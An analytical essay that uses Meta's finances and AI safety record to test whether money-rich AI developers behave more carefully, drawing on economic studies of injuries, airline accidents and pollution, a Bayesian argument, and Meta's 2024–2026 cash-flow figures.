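# Meta's AI safety record as a test of whether a rich company behaves more safely

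## The claim that money pressure weakens AI safety, and how one company can test it

The financial-pressure hypothesis is the claim that AI developers short of money spend less on safety, and release models sooner, than they would if they had plenty. It is a common explanation for why companies whose own leaders warn of serious dangers still hurry their testing. Training a leading AI model is very expensive, and two of the best-known developers, OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Anthropic (which makes Claude), have depended on outside investors to pay for it. Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, has paid for its AI mainly from advertising profits, which makes it a natural test of the hypothesis. If lack of money makes developers careless, a developer with enough wealth and income to pay for safety work, delays and damages without outside funding should have taken more care.

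People who blame money for weak safety practice have made several different claims, and how much Meta's record can settle depends on the exact claim.

### How a shortage of money could weaken safety

A developer with little money can cut back on safety in three ways. It can hire fewer safety staff and give them less computing power. It can shorten the tests between finishing a model and releasing it. Or it can release the model earlier, because a new model brings in customers and gives the company something to show investors before the next funding round.

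A hypothetical example shows why the last two may tempt a company more than the first. Suppose a start-up has $600 million in the bank and loses $50 million a month, so its money will run out in a year. It plans to release a model in month eight and spend the remaining four months using the sales to attract new funding. Its safety team asks for two more months of testing, at a cost of $5 million. That is only a tenth of one month's losses, but the delay would take up half the time the company had set aside for raising money. A company with $50 billion in yearly profit would also lose two months of sales, and perhaps some customers to a rival, but its survival through the next year would not be in doubt.

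In April 2025 eight people, some of them OpenAI staff and some outside testers, told the Financial Times that OpenAI had given them "just days" for evaluations that would normally take several months, according to TechBriefly (2025). OpenAI had allowed six months for GPT-4, an earlier model, and testers found some concerning capabilities only after two months. A test lasting days would presumably have missed them. Lack of cash may not have been the cause of the shorter tests. *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*, Windows Central's account of the same story, gave the motive as keeping a lead over rival labs, which a rich company might also want.

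*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) applies to AI an economic theory of why a company in financial trouble would take less care. (Trout works for a company that insures AI, and argues for compulsory insurance.) The theory comes from a 2017 model by Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric, in which a company can fail because its profits are too low or because an accident leaves it with damages it cannot pay. Spending on precaution uses up cash, so it raises the first risk while lowering the second. A company that mainly fears low profits will take less care than is best for society, while one that mainly fears an accident may take more than is best, since its owners could lose all their future profits as well as what the company has now. Trout puts AI start-ups in the first group. They are spending cash fast and must grow as promised to keep their backers, so they worry less about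 a rare and uncertain catastrophe.

Wealth could also make a company more careful by giving it something to lose. Lawyers call an injurer "judgment-proof" if it has too few assets to compensate its victims. Trout asked which AI developers could pay $20 billion in damages, about the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Meta, Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon clearly could, but many start-ups could not, given their finances in 2025. Precaution can be cheap for a nearly bankrupt company, since the money would otherwise go to its victims, but this matters little for very unlikely disasters, which are what worry people most about AI.

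Trout nevertheless concluded, with some surprise, that thin assets are not the industry's main problem. Trout's gut feeling was that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI would not act much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash at all times. Trout thinks the race for market share does more damage, and that fear of going under makes the race worse. But the thought experiment shows less than it seems to, because the companies couldn't spend the required cash, so it would give them no slack, meaning money not already committed to something else. Trout makes much the same objection to Evans and Gilpatric, who favor minimum asset requirements. A company might still behave differently if it had $20 billion it was free to spend.

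A shortage of money should harm some kinds of safety work more than others. Customers dislike a chatbot that makes things up, so fixing this increases sales, and a poor developer has as much reason to do it as a rich one. Trout expects developers to neglect safety work that brings no such reward, especially work on rare catastrophes whose victims would mostly not be customers. If the hypothesis is right, rich and poor developers should differ most in this kind of work.

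### Needing money, wanting more of it, and owing investors a return

People use "commercial pressure" to describe three different situations. A company may lack money and risk failing without it, it may have enough and want more, or its managers may have to show a return to its owners or funders. Only the first is a shortage of money, so a rich company can avoid it and still feel the other two in full.

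Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has come closest to claiming financial need. *Anthropic was supposed to be a 'safe' alternative to OpenAI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes him as saying in a February 2026 interview, "The pressure to survive economically, while also keeping our values, is just incredible." He had said before that if Anthropic sat on the sidelines it would lose and "stop existing as a company." Yet Anthropic had just raised $30 billion at a $380 billion valuation, and Amodei went straight on to talk about sustaining tenfold annual revenue growth. A company in that position may well fear for its survival, because its costs are huge and its investors expect the growth to continue, but it has become hard to distinguish what it needs to survive from what it wants.

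The claim also appears in reverse, as praise for having a rich parent company. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026) presents DeepMind's sale to Google as the source of the lab's freedom to do research without worrying so much about revenue. Demis Hassabis, who runs the lab, said he felt no immediate pressure to make "knee-jerk decisions," but he was answering a question about whether to put advertisements in a chatbot, and freedom from one commercial temptation is weak evidence about safety testing. He was also discussing advertisements when he said of OpenAI, in remarks that 9to5Google reported, "Maybe they feel they need to make more revenue." Google's money also would not remove a lab leader's desire to win. In the Axios article, Hassabis's biographer, Sebastian Mallaby, described the standard criticism of him as a man so consumed with winning that it distorts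 DeepMind's mission.

Other critics blame the pursuit of profit, which can also affect companies that already have plenty of money. Experts told CNBC in May 2025 that companies were taking more and more shortcuts in safety testing (reposted by Newsio, 2025). The explanation given was the potential revenue, which some analysts were predicting would reach $1 trillion a year by 2028. A year earlier, 13 current and former AI company employees, 11 of them from OpenAI, had published a letter saying that the leading companies could not be trusted. The Atlantic's *OpenAI Is Just Facebook Now* described the situation as a familiar story of corporate greed, with careful safety procedures giving way to fast launches.

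Zoë Hitzig, who resigned from OpenAI over its move into advertising, warned in an essay republished by DT Next that advertising would give the company "strong incentives to override its own rules." She cited Facebook as a precedent. It had promised users control of their data and votes on policy changes, she wrote, but both promises eroded under a business model that rewarded engagement above all. If she is right, the income that frees Meta from financial need has also pulled it away from its commitments. Her examples concern privacy, not AI, and they are one critic's reading of the history, but they suggest that the source of a company's money matters as well as the amount.

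Investors can also keep managers from slowing down even when the managers would prefer to. According to *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race* (Bove, 2026), the AI researcher Stuart Russell believes that the heads of the main AI companies all want to "disarm" but cannot do so alone, because competitors would overtake them and their investors would remove them. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that public companies' need to show progress every quarter leaves little room for safety work that takes months or years. Neither source gives an example of investors forcing a release.

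Anthropic's stock market debut in November 2026 greatly reduced its need for money but may have increased the pressure from investors. The company raised $81.3 billion from the offering and another $26 billion in a private sale of shares, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). But critics expected the listing to strain Anthropic's promise to put safety ahead of commercial success, and The Irish Times' *Will Anthropic's $2tn IPO make AI safer or more dangerous?* (2026) had raised the same worry about investors' demands two months earlier. Anthropic should now become more careful if the need for money is what weakens safety, and less careful if investor pressure is.

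Weak AI safety also has explanations in which money plays a smaller part or none. One is the race between companies. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, said in *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) that even companies with the best intentions have a reason to rush products out before a competitor does. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that by September 2026, AI leaders were asking governments and rivals to impose restraint because they could not safely slow down on their own. Another explanation is that much of the harm falls on people outside the company. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this as an ordinary market failure, in which a company that does not bear the cost of a harm has too little reason to prevent it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy,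 2026) reaches a related result with a mathematical model in which one company supplies a language model to several competing businesses. The supplier may invest too little in safety because it does not collect the full benefit of what it spends, and having more cash would not change that.

Insiders do not always say which of these pressures they mean. Fortune quoted the safety researcher Mrinank Sharma, who resigned from Anthropic in February 2026, as writing that people there "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most." He could have meant a cash shortage, a race with competitors, or the ordinary friction of a growing company.

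### Meta, and what counts as safety conduct

Meta sells advertising on its social networks and has done AI research since 2013. From 2023 it became known for Llama, a family of open-weight models. Anyone can download, run and alter their trained parameters, and Meta cannot recall them once they are released. Meta also offers an assistant, Meta AI, and AI characters, which are chatbots with a persona, made mainly for conversation and company rather than tasks. In 2025 it set up a superintelligence lab and spent over $14 billion to bring in Alexandr Wang and a group of engineers from his company, Scale AI. Their first big model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026 and was proprietary, unlike the Llama models. In June, CNBC judged that Meta was relevant again in AI but still far behind OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, in an article quoted in Slashdot's *Will Meta's $14 Billion Bet on AI Ever Pay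 Off?* Mark Zuckerberg, the founder and chief executive, controls most of the shareholder votes.

The investor Trace Cohen contrasted Meta with developers that have to raise capital by saying that "Meta prints the money." *It's not just Sam Altman warning about an AI bubble* (Lazarus, 2025) reports that Zuckerberg drew the same contrast in September 2025. He said that OpenAI and Anthropic faced an open question about how long they could keep raising funds, while Meta's survival did not depend on AI. Windows Central quoted him as saying, "We're not at risk of going out of business." But he also said that, although misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, building too slowly would be worse, because Meta might then be out of position when superintelligence arrived. By his own account, then, Meta is financially secure but still racing to build AI. It also faces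 pressure from investors. In the CNBC article, an analyst who recommends the stock wanted more proof that Meta could sell its AI.

Whether Meta behaved well is too vague a question to check against evidence. Safety conduct, as the term is used from here on, means what a company does about risk, and it has three parts:

- **Testing and release.** Does the company look for dangerous abilities before it releases a model, with enough time to act on what it finds? Open weights raise the stakes, since a mistake is permanent.
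- **Risk process.** Does it publish a frontier-risk framework (its rules for finding, testing and responding to catastrophic risks from its most capable models), and does it follow those rules?
- **Product rules.** What does it allow its chatbots to say and do, particularly with children, and does it enforce the limits?

Safety measures differ in cost, which affects what we can infer from a failure. Testing takes staff, computing power and time, so a poor company could honestly say it couldn't afford more. A safety framework is cheap to write but may be expensive to follow. A rule about what a chatbot may say to a child costs almost nothing to write, though it may reduce engagement. Lack of money is therefore a weak excuse for any company that gets such a rule wrong.

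It is also fair to judge Meta against the rest of the industry. Outside testers depend on access that companies grant voluntarily, and short testing windows are a common complaint, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). If Meta gave testers too little time, that would be a failing, but one it shared with developers that had less money.

### What one company can prove

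One rich company that behaves badly can disprove the claim that money is enough for good conduct. But the company must have had money to spare when it made the decision, and its conduct must be bad by a standard that does not shift to fit the case. Enormous profits alone do not meet the first condition, because a company can commit all of them to data centers and then feel short of money.

Few people believe that money is enough, however. The more plausible claim is that money helps on average, and one company hardly touches that. Suppose the hypothesis gives a rich company a 60% chance of good conduct, while a rival theory, on which money makes no difference, gives it 50%. Suppose too that we start out thinking the two equally likely. Now we observe one rich company, and it behaves badly. The hypothesis gave that outcome a 40% chance and the rival gave it 50%, so by Bayes' rule:

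odds on the hypothesis = 1 × (0.40 ÷ 0.50) = 0.8

probability of the hypothesis = 0.8 ÷ (1 + 0.8) ≈ 44%

Meta's bad conduct has lowered our estimate of the hypothesis's probability from 50% to 44%. Good conduct would have raised it about as much, to 55%. On these numbers, ten rich companies would all have to behave badly, independently of one another, to bring the probability below 10%. Fewer than ten AI developers are as rich as Meta, and they are far from independent because they watch and copy one another.

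The result depends on how probable the hypothesis makes good conduct by a rich company. If that probability had been 95%, the same bad behavior would have cut the hypothesis's own probability from 50% to about 9%. At 100%, it would have cut it to zero, as it does for the universal claim. So anyone using Meta as an argument should first say how strong a claim they are arguing against.

Meta's record alone can't show whether money helps on average, because that claim compares rich developers with poor ones. A poorer Meta might have behaved even worse, but nobody can observe that company. The nearest substitutes are other developers, which differ from Meta in much besides wealth, and Meta itself in years when it had less cash to spare. The second comparison is better, but it is still hard to separate the effect of money from everything else that changed in those years. Internal documents can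 also help, since they sometimes record why people made a decision. A memo overruling a safety team to protect engagement, with no mention of the budget, would be better evidence of the cause than the release date alone.

### What each version predicts for Meta

The versions can now be set side by side, together with the two rival explanations, before any of the evidence comes in.

| Explanation | What Meta's record should show | What would count against it |
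|---|---|---|
| Money is enough for good conduct | Good conduct in all three parts whenever Meta had slack | One clear, serious lapse in such a period |
| Money helps on average (need) | Conduct somewhat better than that of poorer developers, and worse as spare cash shrinks | Little from Meta alone; more if poorer developers do better, or if Meta's conduct improves as its cash falls |
| Wanting more money (profit-seeking) | Lapses where caution would cost engagement or sales, in rich years too | Costly caution in the products that earn most |
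| Owing investors a return | Lapses when shareholders are impatient for results from AI | Lapses while shareholders are content, or while Zuckerberg is overriding them |
| Racing | Hurried releases when Meta is behind or a rival has just moved | Careful, slow releases while behind |
| Harm falls on others | Weak work on risks to outsiders, better work on faults that customers notice | Heavy spending on risks that no customer pays to avoid |

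Several of these overlap. Racing, profit-seeking and investor pressure explain about equally well why a rich company that has fallen behind would hurry a release, so one such release could not show which was the cause. The row on investors is the hardest to apply to Meta, because Mark Zuckerberg, its founder, has most of the votes and can ignore shareholders who would remove another chief executive. If he still does what they want, it is because he wants the same thing or cares about the share price for his own reasons, such as paying employees in stock.

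## What other industries show about cash and safety

Economists have studied the link between money and safety for decades in industries where they can count the harm. American employers log injuries, airline crashes are hard to hide, and factories must report the toxic chemicals they release. These studies mostly support the milder version of the financial-pressure hypothesis, that money improves safety on average. But the effects are modest, and they look weakest among the largest companies, which are most like Meta.

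### Why wealth might make a company safer

According to what management researchers call the slack-resources theory, companies behave better when they can afford to. Waddock and Graves tested this theory on 469 large US companies in *The Corporate Social Performance-Financial Performance Link* (1997). An independent firm had rated each company on eight matters, including its products, its treatment of employees and its effect on the environment. Companies with higher profits in 1989 had better ratings in 1990, even after accounting for size, debt and industry.

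However, good ratings in 1990 also predicted higher profits in 1991, so profits and ratings may each improve the other, or good management may improve both. With only one year of ratings, the study could not show whether a given company improved as it got richer. Waddock and Graves also admitted that some companies might be "posturing," doing just enough to avoid bad publicity at the lowest cost. *Slack‐resources hypothesis*, a later study of 624 listed US companies, again found that financial success came before better social performance, but the spare money went to particular areas, such as product issues. A rich company might therefore still be careless in other areas.

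Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, formalized another argument, that a company too poor to pay its victims has too little reason to take care. Suppose a company's product has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion in harm. That risk costs society $100 million on average, so society should be willing to spend up to that much to remove it. But a company worth only $1 billion can't lose more than that, so the same risk costs it just $10 million on average. It would turn down an $11 million precaution that eliminated the risk.

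Most safety work reduces a risk without removing it, and Shavell's model allows for this. Let x be what the company spends on care, p(x) the chance of an accident at that level of care, L the harm an accident would do, and y the company's assets. If we ignore any dislike of risk for its own sake, then:

total cost to society = x + p(x) × L

total cost to the company = x + p(x) × y, when y is less than L

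The company chooses the x that minimizes its own total. To continue the example, suppose each round of testing costs $8 million and halves the remaining risk. A round is worth buying if it saves more than $8 million.

| Round of testing | Chance of accident afterwards | Saving to society, or to a company worth $10 billion or more | Saving to a company worth $4 billion | Saving to a company worth $1 billion |
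|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | $50 million | $20 million | $5 million |
| 2 | 0.25% | $25 million | $10 million | $2.5 million |
| 3 | 0.125% | $12.5 million | $5 million | $1.25 million |
| 4 | 0.0625% | $6.25 million | $2.5 million | $0.6 million |

Society would want three rounds, but the $4 billion company buys two and the $1 billion company buys none. Shavell proved more generally that below some level of assets an injurer takes no care, and above it care rises with assets. But a company worth $1 trillion buys three rounds, the same as one worth $10 billion. Once a company can pay for all the harm it might do, more wealth gives it no reason to be more careful. Meta, which has paid large legal settlements without endangering its survival, is probably past that point for all but the worst disasters.

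How much testing a company buys also depends on the legal rule. The table is based on strict liability, under which a company pays for any harm it causes. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than the law requires. If the law required three rounds, the $4 billion company would buy all three, because $24 million of testing would free it from liability. Stopping at two would cost it $16 million plus an expected $10 million in damages. The $1 billion company would still buy none. Shavell also pointed out that limited assets affect whether a company takes up a dangerous activity at all. An electric utility with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, because it would not have to pay for most of that damage.

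The slack-resources theory concerns a company's spare cash, while Shavell's concerns all the assets it could lose in court. A company that spends its cash on data centers uses up its slack, but it still owns the data centers, and a court can make it sell them to pay damages. If its safety work then got worse, that would fit the slack-resources theory better than Shavell's.

### Injuries, air accidents and pollution

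*Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) linked government injury records for 2002 to 2009 from more than 25,000 US workplaces to the accounts of the 2,251 companies that owned them. The workplaces averaged about four injuries a year for every 100 employees. Cohn and Wardlaw expected companies short of money to cut safety spending early, because its benefits are slow to appear and hard to prove to investors.

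Debt had the clearest effect. When a company's debt rose by one standard deviation, or about 22% of its assets, its injury rate rose the following year by 5.6% of the average rate. For injuries bad enough to keep someone off work, the rise was 6.5%. Later debt did not predict earlier injuries, so it is less likely that the accidents caused the debt. Companies with more cash had fewer injuries, but this link disappeared when Cohn and Wardlaw compared each workplace with itself over time. Perhaps the companies with plenty of cash were better run.

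To get better evidence of cause and effect, researchers looked at three events that changed companies' cash flow for reasons that had little to do with safety. In 2004, a tax holiday let companies bring foreign profits home at a rate of 5.25% instead of 35%. The financial crisis strained the finances of companies whose debts happened to fall due in 2008. Swings in the oil price changed how much money oil companies had for their other businesses. In all three cases, workplaces whose owners gained cash had fewer injuries than similar workplaces elsewhere, and those whose owners lost cash had more. A change of one standard deviation in cash flow changed injuries by 8.4% to 11.9%.

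That effect is for a large difference in cash, since one standard deviation was a yearly cash flow worth almost 15% of a company's total assets. The tax holiday brought in only about 4% of assets, and Cohn and Wardlaw estimate that it cut injuries by about 2.4%. Each test also has a weakness. Injury trends in the two groups already differed before the crisis, and the oil test covered just 19 companies. The tax result lost statistical significance in one of two models when Cohn and Wardlaw matched workplaces within the same industry. Still, it seems unlikely that all three tests are wrong in the same direction.

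In the tax and oil tests, extra cash reduced injuries more at companies with heavy debts. This suggests that money improves safety mainly by relieving a shortage, so a company that was never short has less to gain. Rich companies can also create shortages within their own budgets. Cohn and Wardlaw mention the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 workers. BP was one of the largest oil companies in the world, but federal investigators blamed the explosion partly on a decision not to replace a worn valve, made under pressure to cut costs.

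Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, followed 35 large US airlines from 1957 to 1986 and tested whether their operating profit margins predicted accidents a year later. A margin 7.6 percentage points higher (one standard deviation) was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents, equivalent to a fall from 3.42 to 3.17 per million departures at early 1980s rates. The basic estimate was just short of statistical significance. But the estimate became larger and more precise when Rose compared each airline with itself in better and worse years, so good management, which could both raise profits and prevent accidents, probably doesn't explain the whole effect.

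Rose then divided the airlines by size and found the strongest effect among the small ones. For the six largest, which included American, Delta and United, profit had no clear effect on accidents. The accident figures could not rule out that the effect was the same for airlines of every size, so Rose also looked at "incidents," hazards that stopped short of an accident and are far more common. Among small airlines, each extra percentage point of profit margin went with 4% to 8% fewer incidents. The largest airlines reported more incidents in more profitable years, although a careful airline may simply report more of them.

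Rose offered several reasons why the largest airlines might differ. They may have had "deeper pockets" or easier access to outside finance, so that a bad year never forced them to cut safety. Or the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines, may have watched them so closely that they had little freedom to cut it. Which explanation is right matters for Meta, because it has the money but no regulator comparable to the FAA inspecting its AI models.

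Pollution is a closer parallel to AI than injuries or air crashes, since most of its victims neither work for the company nor buy from it. Xu and Kim (2022), in *Financial Constraints and Corporate Environmental Policies*, found that US companies release more toxic chemicals when they are short of money. They used federal records of releases from 1990 to 2014 and looked at three sources of financial relief: the 2004 tax holiday, rises in the value of real estate that companies could borrow against, and flows of money into mutual funds that pushed up companies' share prices. In their summary, they report that such relief cut toxic releases by 8% to 18%. Goetz (2018), in *Financial Constraints and Corporate Environmental Responsibility*, studied a change in US monetary policy that made borrowing easier for some companies and reached a similar result. Xu and Kim's agreement with Cohn and Wardlaw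 is a little weaker as evidence than it looks, because both teams relied partly on the same tax holiday.

Xu and Kim also estimated the cost to the public when financially constrained companies spend less on pollution control. Such a company cut this spending by 14%, or about $7 million a year for the average company. Using an Environmental Protection Agency estimate that each dollar cut costs the public $60, they put the damage at $428 million. The calculation is rough, but if it is even close, companies were saving small sums by imposing much larger costs on other people.

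Xu and Kim found that the companies cut back selectively. They moved money toward plants in areas where air quality was below the national standard and the penalties for polluting were heavy, and let emissions rise where the rules were looser. Small polluters reacted to financial pressure much more than large ones, which regulators watch more closely. Airlines show the same pattern, and in both industries it is unclear whether size or supervision explains the difference.

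### How spare cash could make things worse

Jensen (1986) made the best-known argument that too much money is bad for a company, in *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers*. Managers like their companies to grow, because growth brings them power and higher pay. They must persuade lenders or investors that their plans make sense if the company has to raise money, but they can go on funding bad projects if it pays for everything itself. Jensen thought debt was a useful remedy, because a company that misses its payments can end up in bankruptcy court.

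Jensen's main example was the oil industry. Oil prices rose tenfold from 1973 to the late 1970s and left the large companies with enormous amounts of cash. They kept spending it on exploration, even though by one estimate each dollar returned only 60 to 90 cents. They also bought businesses they knew little about. Mobil, for instance, bought a retailer, and Exxon bought an office equipment maker.

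Jensen used "free cash flow" to mean the cash left over after a company has funded every project worth more than it costs. Accountants usually mean cash from operations minus spending on property and equipment. The difference matters for a company building data centers. If it spends all its cash on projects that turn out to be worthless, it will report no free cash flow, even though by Jensen's definition it had plenty and wasted it.

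Jensen's evidence was all about wasted money, not safety. Managers who answer to nobody about their spending may not answer to anybody about their risks either, but outside discipline helps safety only if the outsiders care about safety, and lenders and shareholders mostly want to get paid. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) found more injuries at companies whose lenders had gained power over them after a breach of the loan terms. According to The Pump Handle, a public health blog, Judson Caskey and Naim Bugra Ozel found higher injury rates at companies that had only just met analysts' profit forecasts than at those that beat them comfortably or missed them. The wish to hit a target explains this better than a lack of money does, because the companies that missed were presumably doing worse financially.

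Managers' fear for their jobs may have a similar effect. Kang, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Managerial Career Concerns and Corporate Environmental Policies*, studied US states where court rulings had made it harder for executives to move to a rival company. After these rulings, toxic emissions rose at companies based there, especially where the chief executive was at real risk of dismissal. Freedom from outside pressure, which Jensen saw as a danger to shareholders' money, may therefore be good for workers and neighbors. On this evidence, Meta's independence from investors should have been an advantage for safety.

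A more serious problem for the financial-pressure hypothesis is that high demand brings in money but also makes caution more expensive. When the world price of a metal rises, a mine that produces it has more money for safety equipment, but every hour it spends on training or running more slowly costs it more in lost sales. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) separated these two effects in American metal mines and found that the second was stronger. A 1% rise in the price of a mine's own metal led to 0.15% more injuries per full-time worker and 0.13% more violations of safety and health rules.

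The study then looked at mines whose parent company also owned mines producing other metals. When the price of one of those other metals rose, the parent had more cash to share, but the mine's own output was worth no more than before. Injuries at the mine fell. So extra money made mines safer when it came without a reason to speed up production.

### What carries over to AI developers

The mining result may be the most useful one for thinking about Meta. Its advertising profits are like money from a sister mine, because they can pay for safety work without making it more costly to delay an AI model. The AI boom is like a rise in the price of the mine's own metal, because each month of delay now means giving up more revenue. If AI developers behave like mines, Meta should have been more careful than a start-up that faced the same boom without advertising profits, but it could still have become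 less careful than it was before the boom.

A large change in a company's finances usually changed injuries, accidents or emissions by 5% to 20%. Nobody can convert that range directly into the chance that a rich AI developer behaves well, but it fits much better with money helping a little than with money nearly guaranteeing good conduct.

Money might matter more in AI, however. Xu and Kim found that financial constraints had a larger effect on pollution where enforcement and outside monitoring were weak, and both are weak in AI. A developer short of cash can cut its testing without a regulator noticing, but so can a rich developer that would rather spend the money on something else.

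AI differs most from these industries in how hard it is to trace a harm to its source. Investigators can usually establish which airline's plane crashed and why. If a criminal downloads an open-weight model, alters it and uses it in a fraud, the victim may never learn which model it was, and a court might blame only the criminal. This weakens Shavell's argument for wealth, because a company's assets give it a reason to take care only if victims can claim them. Suppose a company worth $100 billion creates a 1% chance of $10 billion in harm, but victims could prove its part in the harm only one time in ten. Its expected loss is 1% × 10% × $10 billion, or $10 million, the same as the $1 billion company's when victims could always prove their case.

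AI also puts different people at risk. Employees in dangerous jobs can demand higher pay, and frightened passengers can choose another airline. Cohn and Wardlaw estimated that each extra injury cost a company about $99,000, so even a selfish employer had some reason to prevent it. Most victims of a cyberattack or an engineered disease would have no similar way to put pressure on the company whose model was used. Having more money makes it easier for a company to protect these people, but does not by itself give it a reason to.

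Finally, the worst AI harms are too rare to count. The airlines in Rose's study averaged 1.3 accidents each per year, and it still took 30 years of data to find the effect of profits. Earlier researchers with shorter records had found little. No such record exists for catastrophes caused by AI, so researchers who want to know whether money makes developers safer have to study what the companies do instead of the harm that results. That can mislead, as an earlier study by Filer and Golbe, which Cohn and Wardlaw discuss, shows. It found that companies with more debt had fewer violations of workplace safety rules, the opposite of what injury figures later suggested. The small sample may be the reason, but Cohn and Wardlaw also suggest that a company short of money may cut the safety spending that inspectors don't check. An AI developer could likewise keep every promise in its published safety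 rules while doing less of the testing those rules don't cover.

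## Meta's accounts and how much financial pressure they show

Meta's record can test the financial-pressure hypothesis only for periods when the company had money to spare, and its accounts show fairly well when those were. Meta had far more cash than it needed in 2024 and for most of 2025. By mid-2026 it was spending almost everything its business brought in, largely on data centers, and in October it set out to raise up to $95 billion from investors.

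### A large surplus that ran out

Advertising brought in $196.2 billion of Meta's $201.0 billion in revenue in 2025, according to the company's full-year results (2026). Meta kept 41% of its revenue as operating profit.

Profit is a poor guide to how much cash a company has, because accountants spread the cost of a data center over many years while the builders want their money now. Free cash flow, in the accountants' sense, comes closer, because it subtracts all capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets, at Meta mostly data centers and servers) as soon as the company pays for it. Meta's results for the second quarter of 2026 give this sum:

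$31.86 billion from operations − $31.08 billion in capital expenditure = $0.78 billion

The table shows how Meta reached this position. Its last row combines Meta's results for the third quarter of 2026 with figures from *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) and *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (EconoTimes, 2026). Dollar amounts are in billions.

| Period | Revenue | Share from advertising | Operating margin | Cash from operations | Capital expenditure | Free cash flow |
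|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $164.5 | 98% | 42% | $91.3 | $39.2 | $52.1 |
| 2025 | $201.0 | 98% | 41% | $115.8 | $72.2 | $43.6 |
| Third quarter 2025 | $51.2 | 98% | 40% | $30.0 | $19.4 | $10.6 |
| Fourth quarter 2025 | $59.9 | 97% | 41% | $36.2 | $22.1 | $14.1 |
| First quarter 2026 | $56.3 | 98% | 41% | $32.2 | $19.8 | $12.4 |
| Second quarter 2026 | $60.8 | 98% | 31% | $31.9 | $31.1 | $0.8 |
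| Third quarter 2026 | $64.6 | 98% | 20% | $32.8 | $34.9 | −$2.1 |

Share buybacks are the best evidence that Meta once had money to spare, because they give shareholders cash that the company could have used for something else. Meta spent $30.1 billion on buybacks in 2024 and $22.9 billion in the first half of 2025. It also held about $43 billion in cash at the start of 2024, not counting securities it could sell quickly.

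Meta stopped buying back shares after the third quarter of 2025 and bought none in the first half of 2026. A pause does not prove that money was tight, since Meta also bought none in the last quarter of 2024, when its free cash flow was $13.2 billion. But this pause lasted much longer, and Meta was borrowing heavily during it. In the next table, also in billions, cash includes securities that Meta could sell quickly.

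| End of | Cash | Long-term debt | Cash minus debt | Buybacks in the quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | $77.8 | $28.8 | $49 | none |
| September 2025 | $44.4 | $28.8 | $16 | $3.3 |
| December 2025 | $81.6 | $58.7 | $23 | none |
| March 2026 | $81.2 | $58.7 | $22 | none |
| June 2026 | $90.3 | $83.7 | $7 | none |

Meta held more cash in June 2026 than it had 18 months earlier, but it had also borrowed about $55 billion in the meantime. Its cash exceeded its debt by only $7 billion, down from $49 billion. Besides building data centers, Meta spent $26.2 billion on buybacks and $18.3 billion on stakes in other companies in the first nine months of 2025.

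By these figures, Meta plainly had money to spare until the autumn of 2025. In each of the next two quarters it still had over $12 billion left after capital expenditure, but it bought back no shares. From April 2026 it had almost nothing left. So a company-wide shortage of money can't explain a safety lapse in 2024 or the first half of 2025, but it might explain one in the summer of 2026, which would need closer examination.

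### A shortage that Meta chose

Meta ran short of cash mostly because it decided to spend more, not because money stopped coming in. By contrast, a start-up whose investors lose interest has a shortage imposed on it, and may have to close whatever it decides.

Meta's quarterly free cash flow fell by $9.8 billion between the third quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. Cash from operations rose by $1.9 billion, but capital expenditure rose by $11.7 billion, so the extra spending accounts for the whole fall. Extra spending also explains why free cash flow was minus $2.1 billion in the next quarter. If Meta had spent only as much on data centers and equipment as a year earlier, it would have had more than $13 billion left over.

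Meta also acted like a company with financial choices. In the second quarter of 2026, it borrowed $24.9 billion and bought $17.8 billion more in marketable securities than it sold or cashed in. Lenders were willing to lend to it, and it didn't need all the money at once.

The $31.9 billion that operations produced in that quarter makes the business look a little stronger than it was. Meta paid $1.5 billion in income tax, compared with $5.1 billion a year earlier. It also added $5.9 billion in accrued expenses and similar liabilities, which are costs it had recorded but not yet paid. Without the lower tax payment and the unpaid costs, operations would have produced closer to $22 billion, still a very large amount and none of it from investors, but free cash flow would have been well below zero.

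Some of the pressure did come from outside. In January 2026, Meta expected capital expenditures of $115 billion to $135 billion for the year. It raised the range to $125 billion to $145 billion in April, mainly because of higher component prices, according to its first-quarter results. A youth-safety settlement also cut third-quarter profit by about $9.9 billion, and in October a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion in penalties over the Cambridge Analytica privacy scandal. Meta plans to appeal the order. The penalty is larger than the $20 billion in damages that Trout used to ask which AI developers could pay for a disaster, but Meta's operations bring in more than that in a single quarter.

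The opposite view is that Meta now needs investors' money. Rijo (2026), in *Meta's forecasts show it must raise hundreds of billions*, concludes from the company's own forecasts that it had to start raising money as soon as the fall of 2026. Almazora (2026), in *Meta plots $95B stock offering as AI spending drains cash flow*, describes the planned share sale as the largest in the company's history and a sign that even the biggest cash generators are under pressure. Hoffman (2026), in *Meta announces $95B offering to fund AI*, reports that about $60 billion of the total was to come from new non-voting shares. The rest would come from ordinary shares and from preferred shares that convert into ordinary ones.

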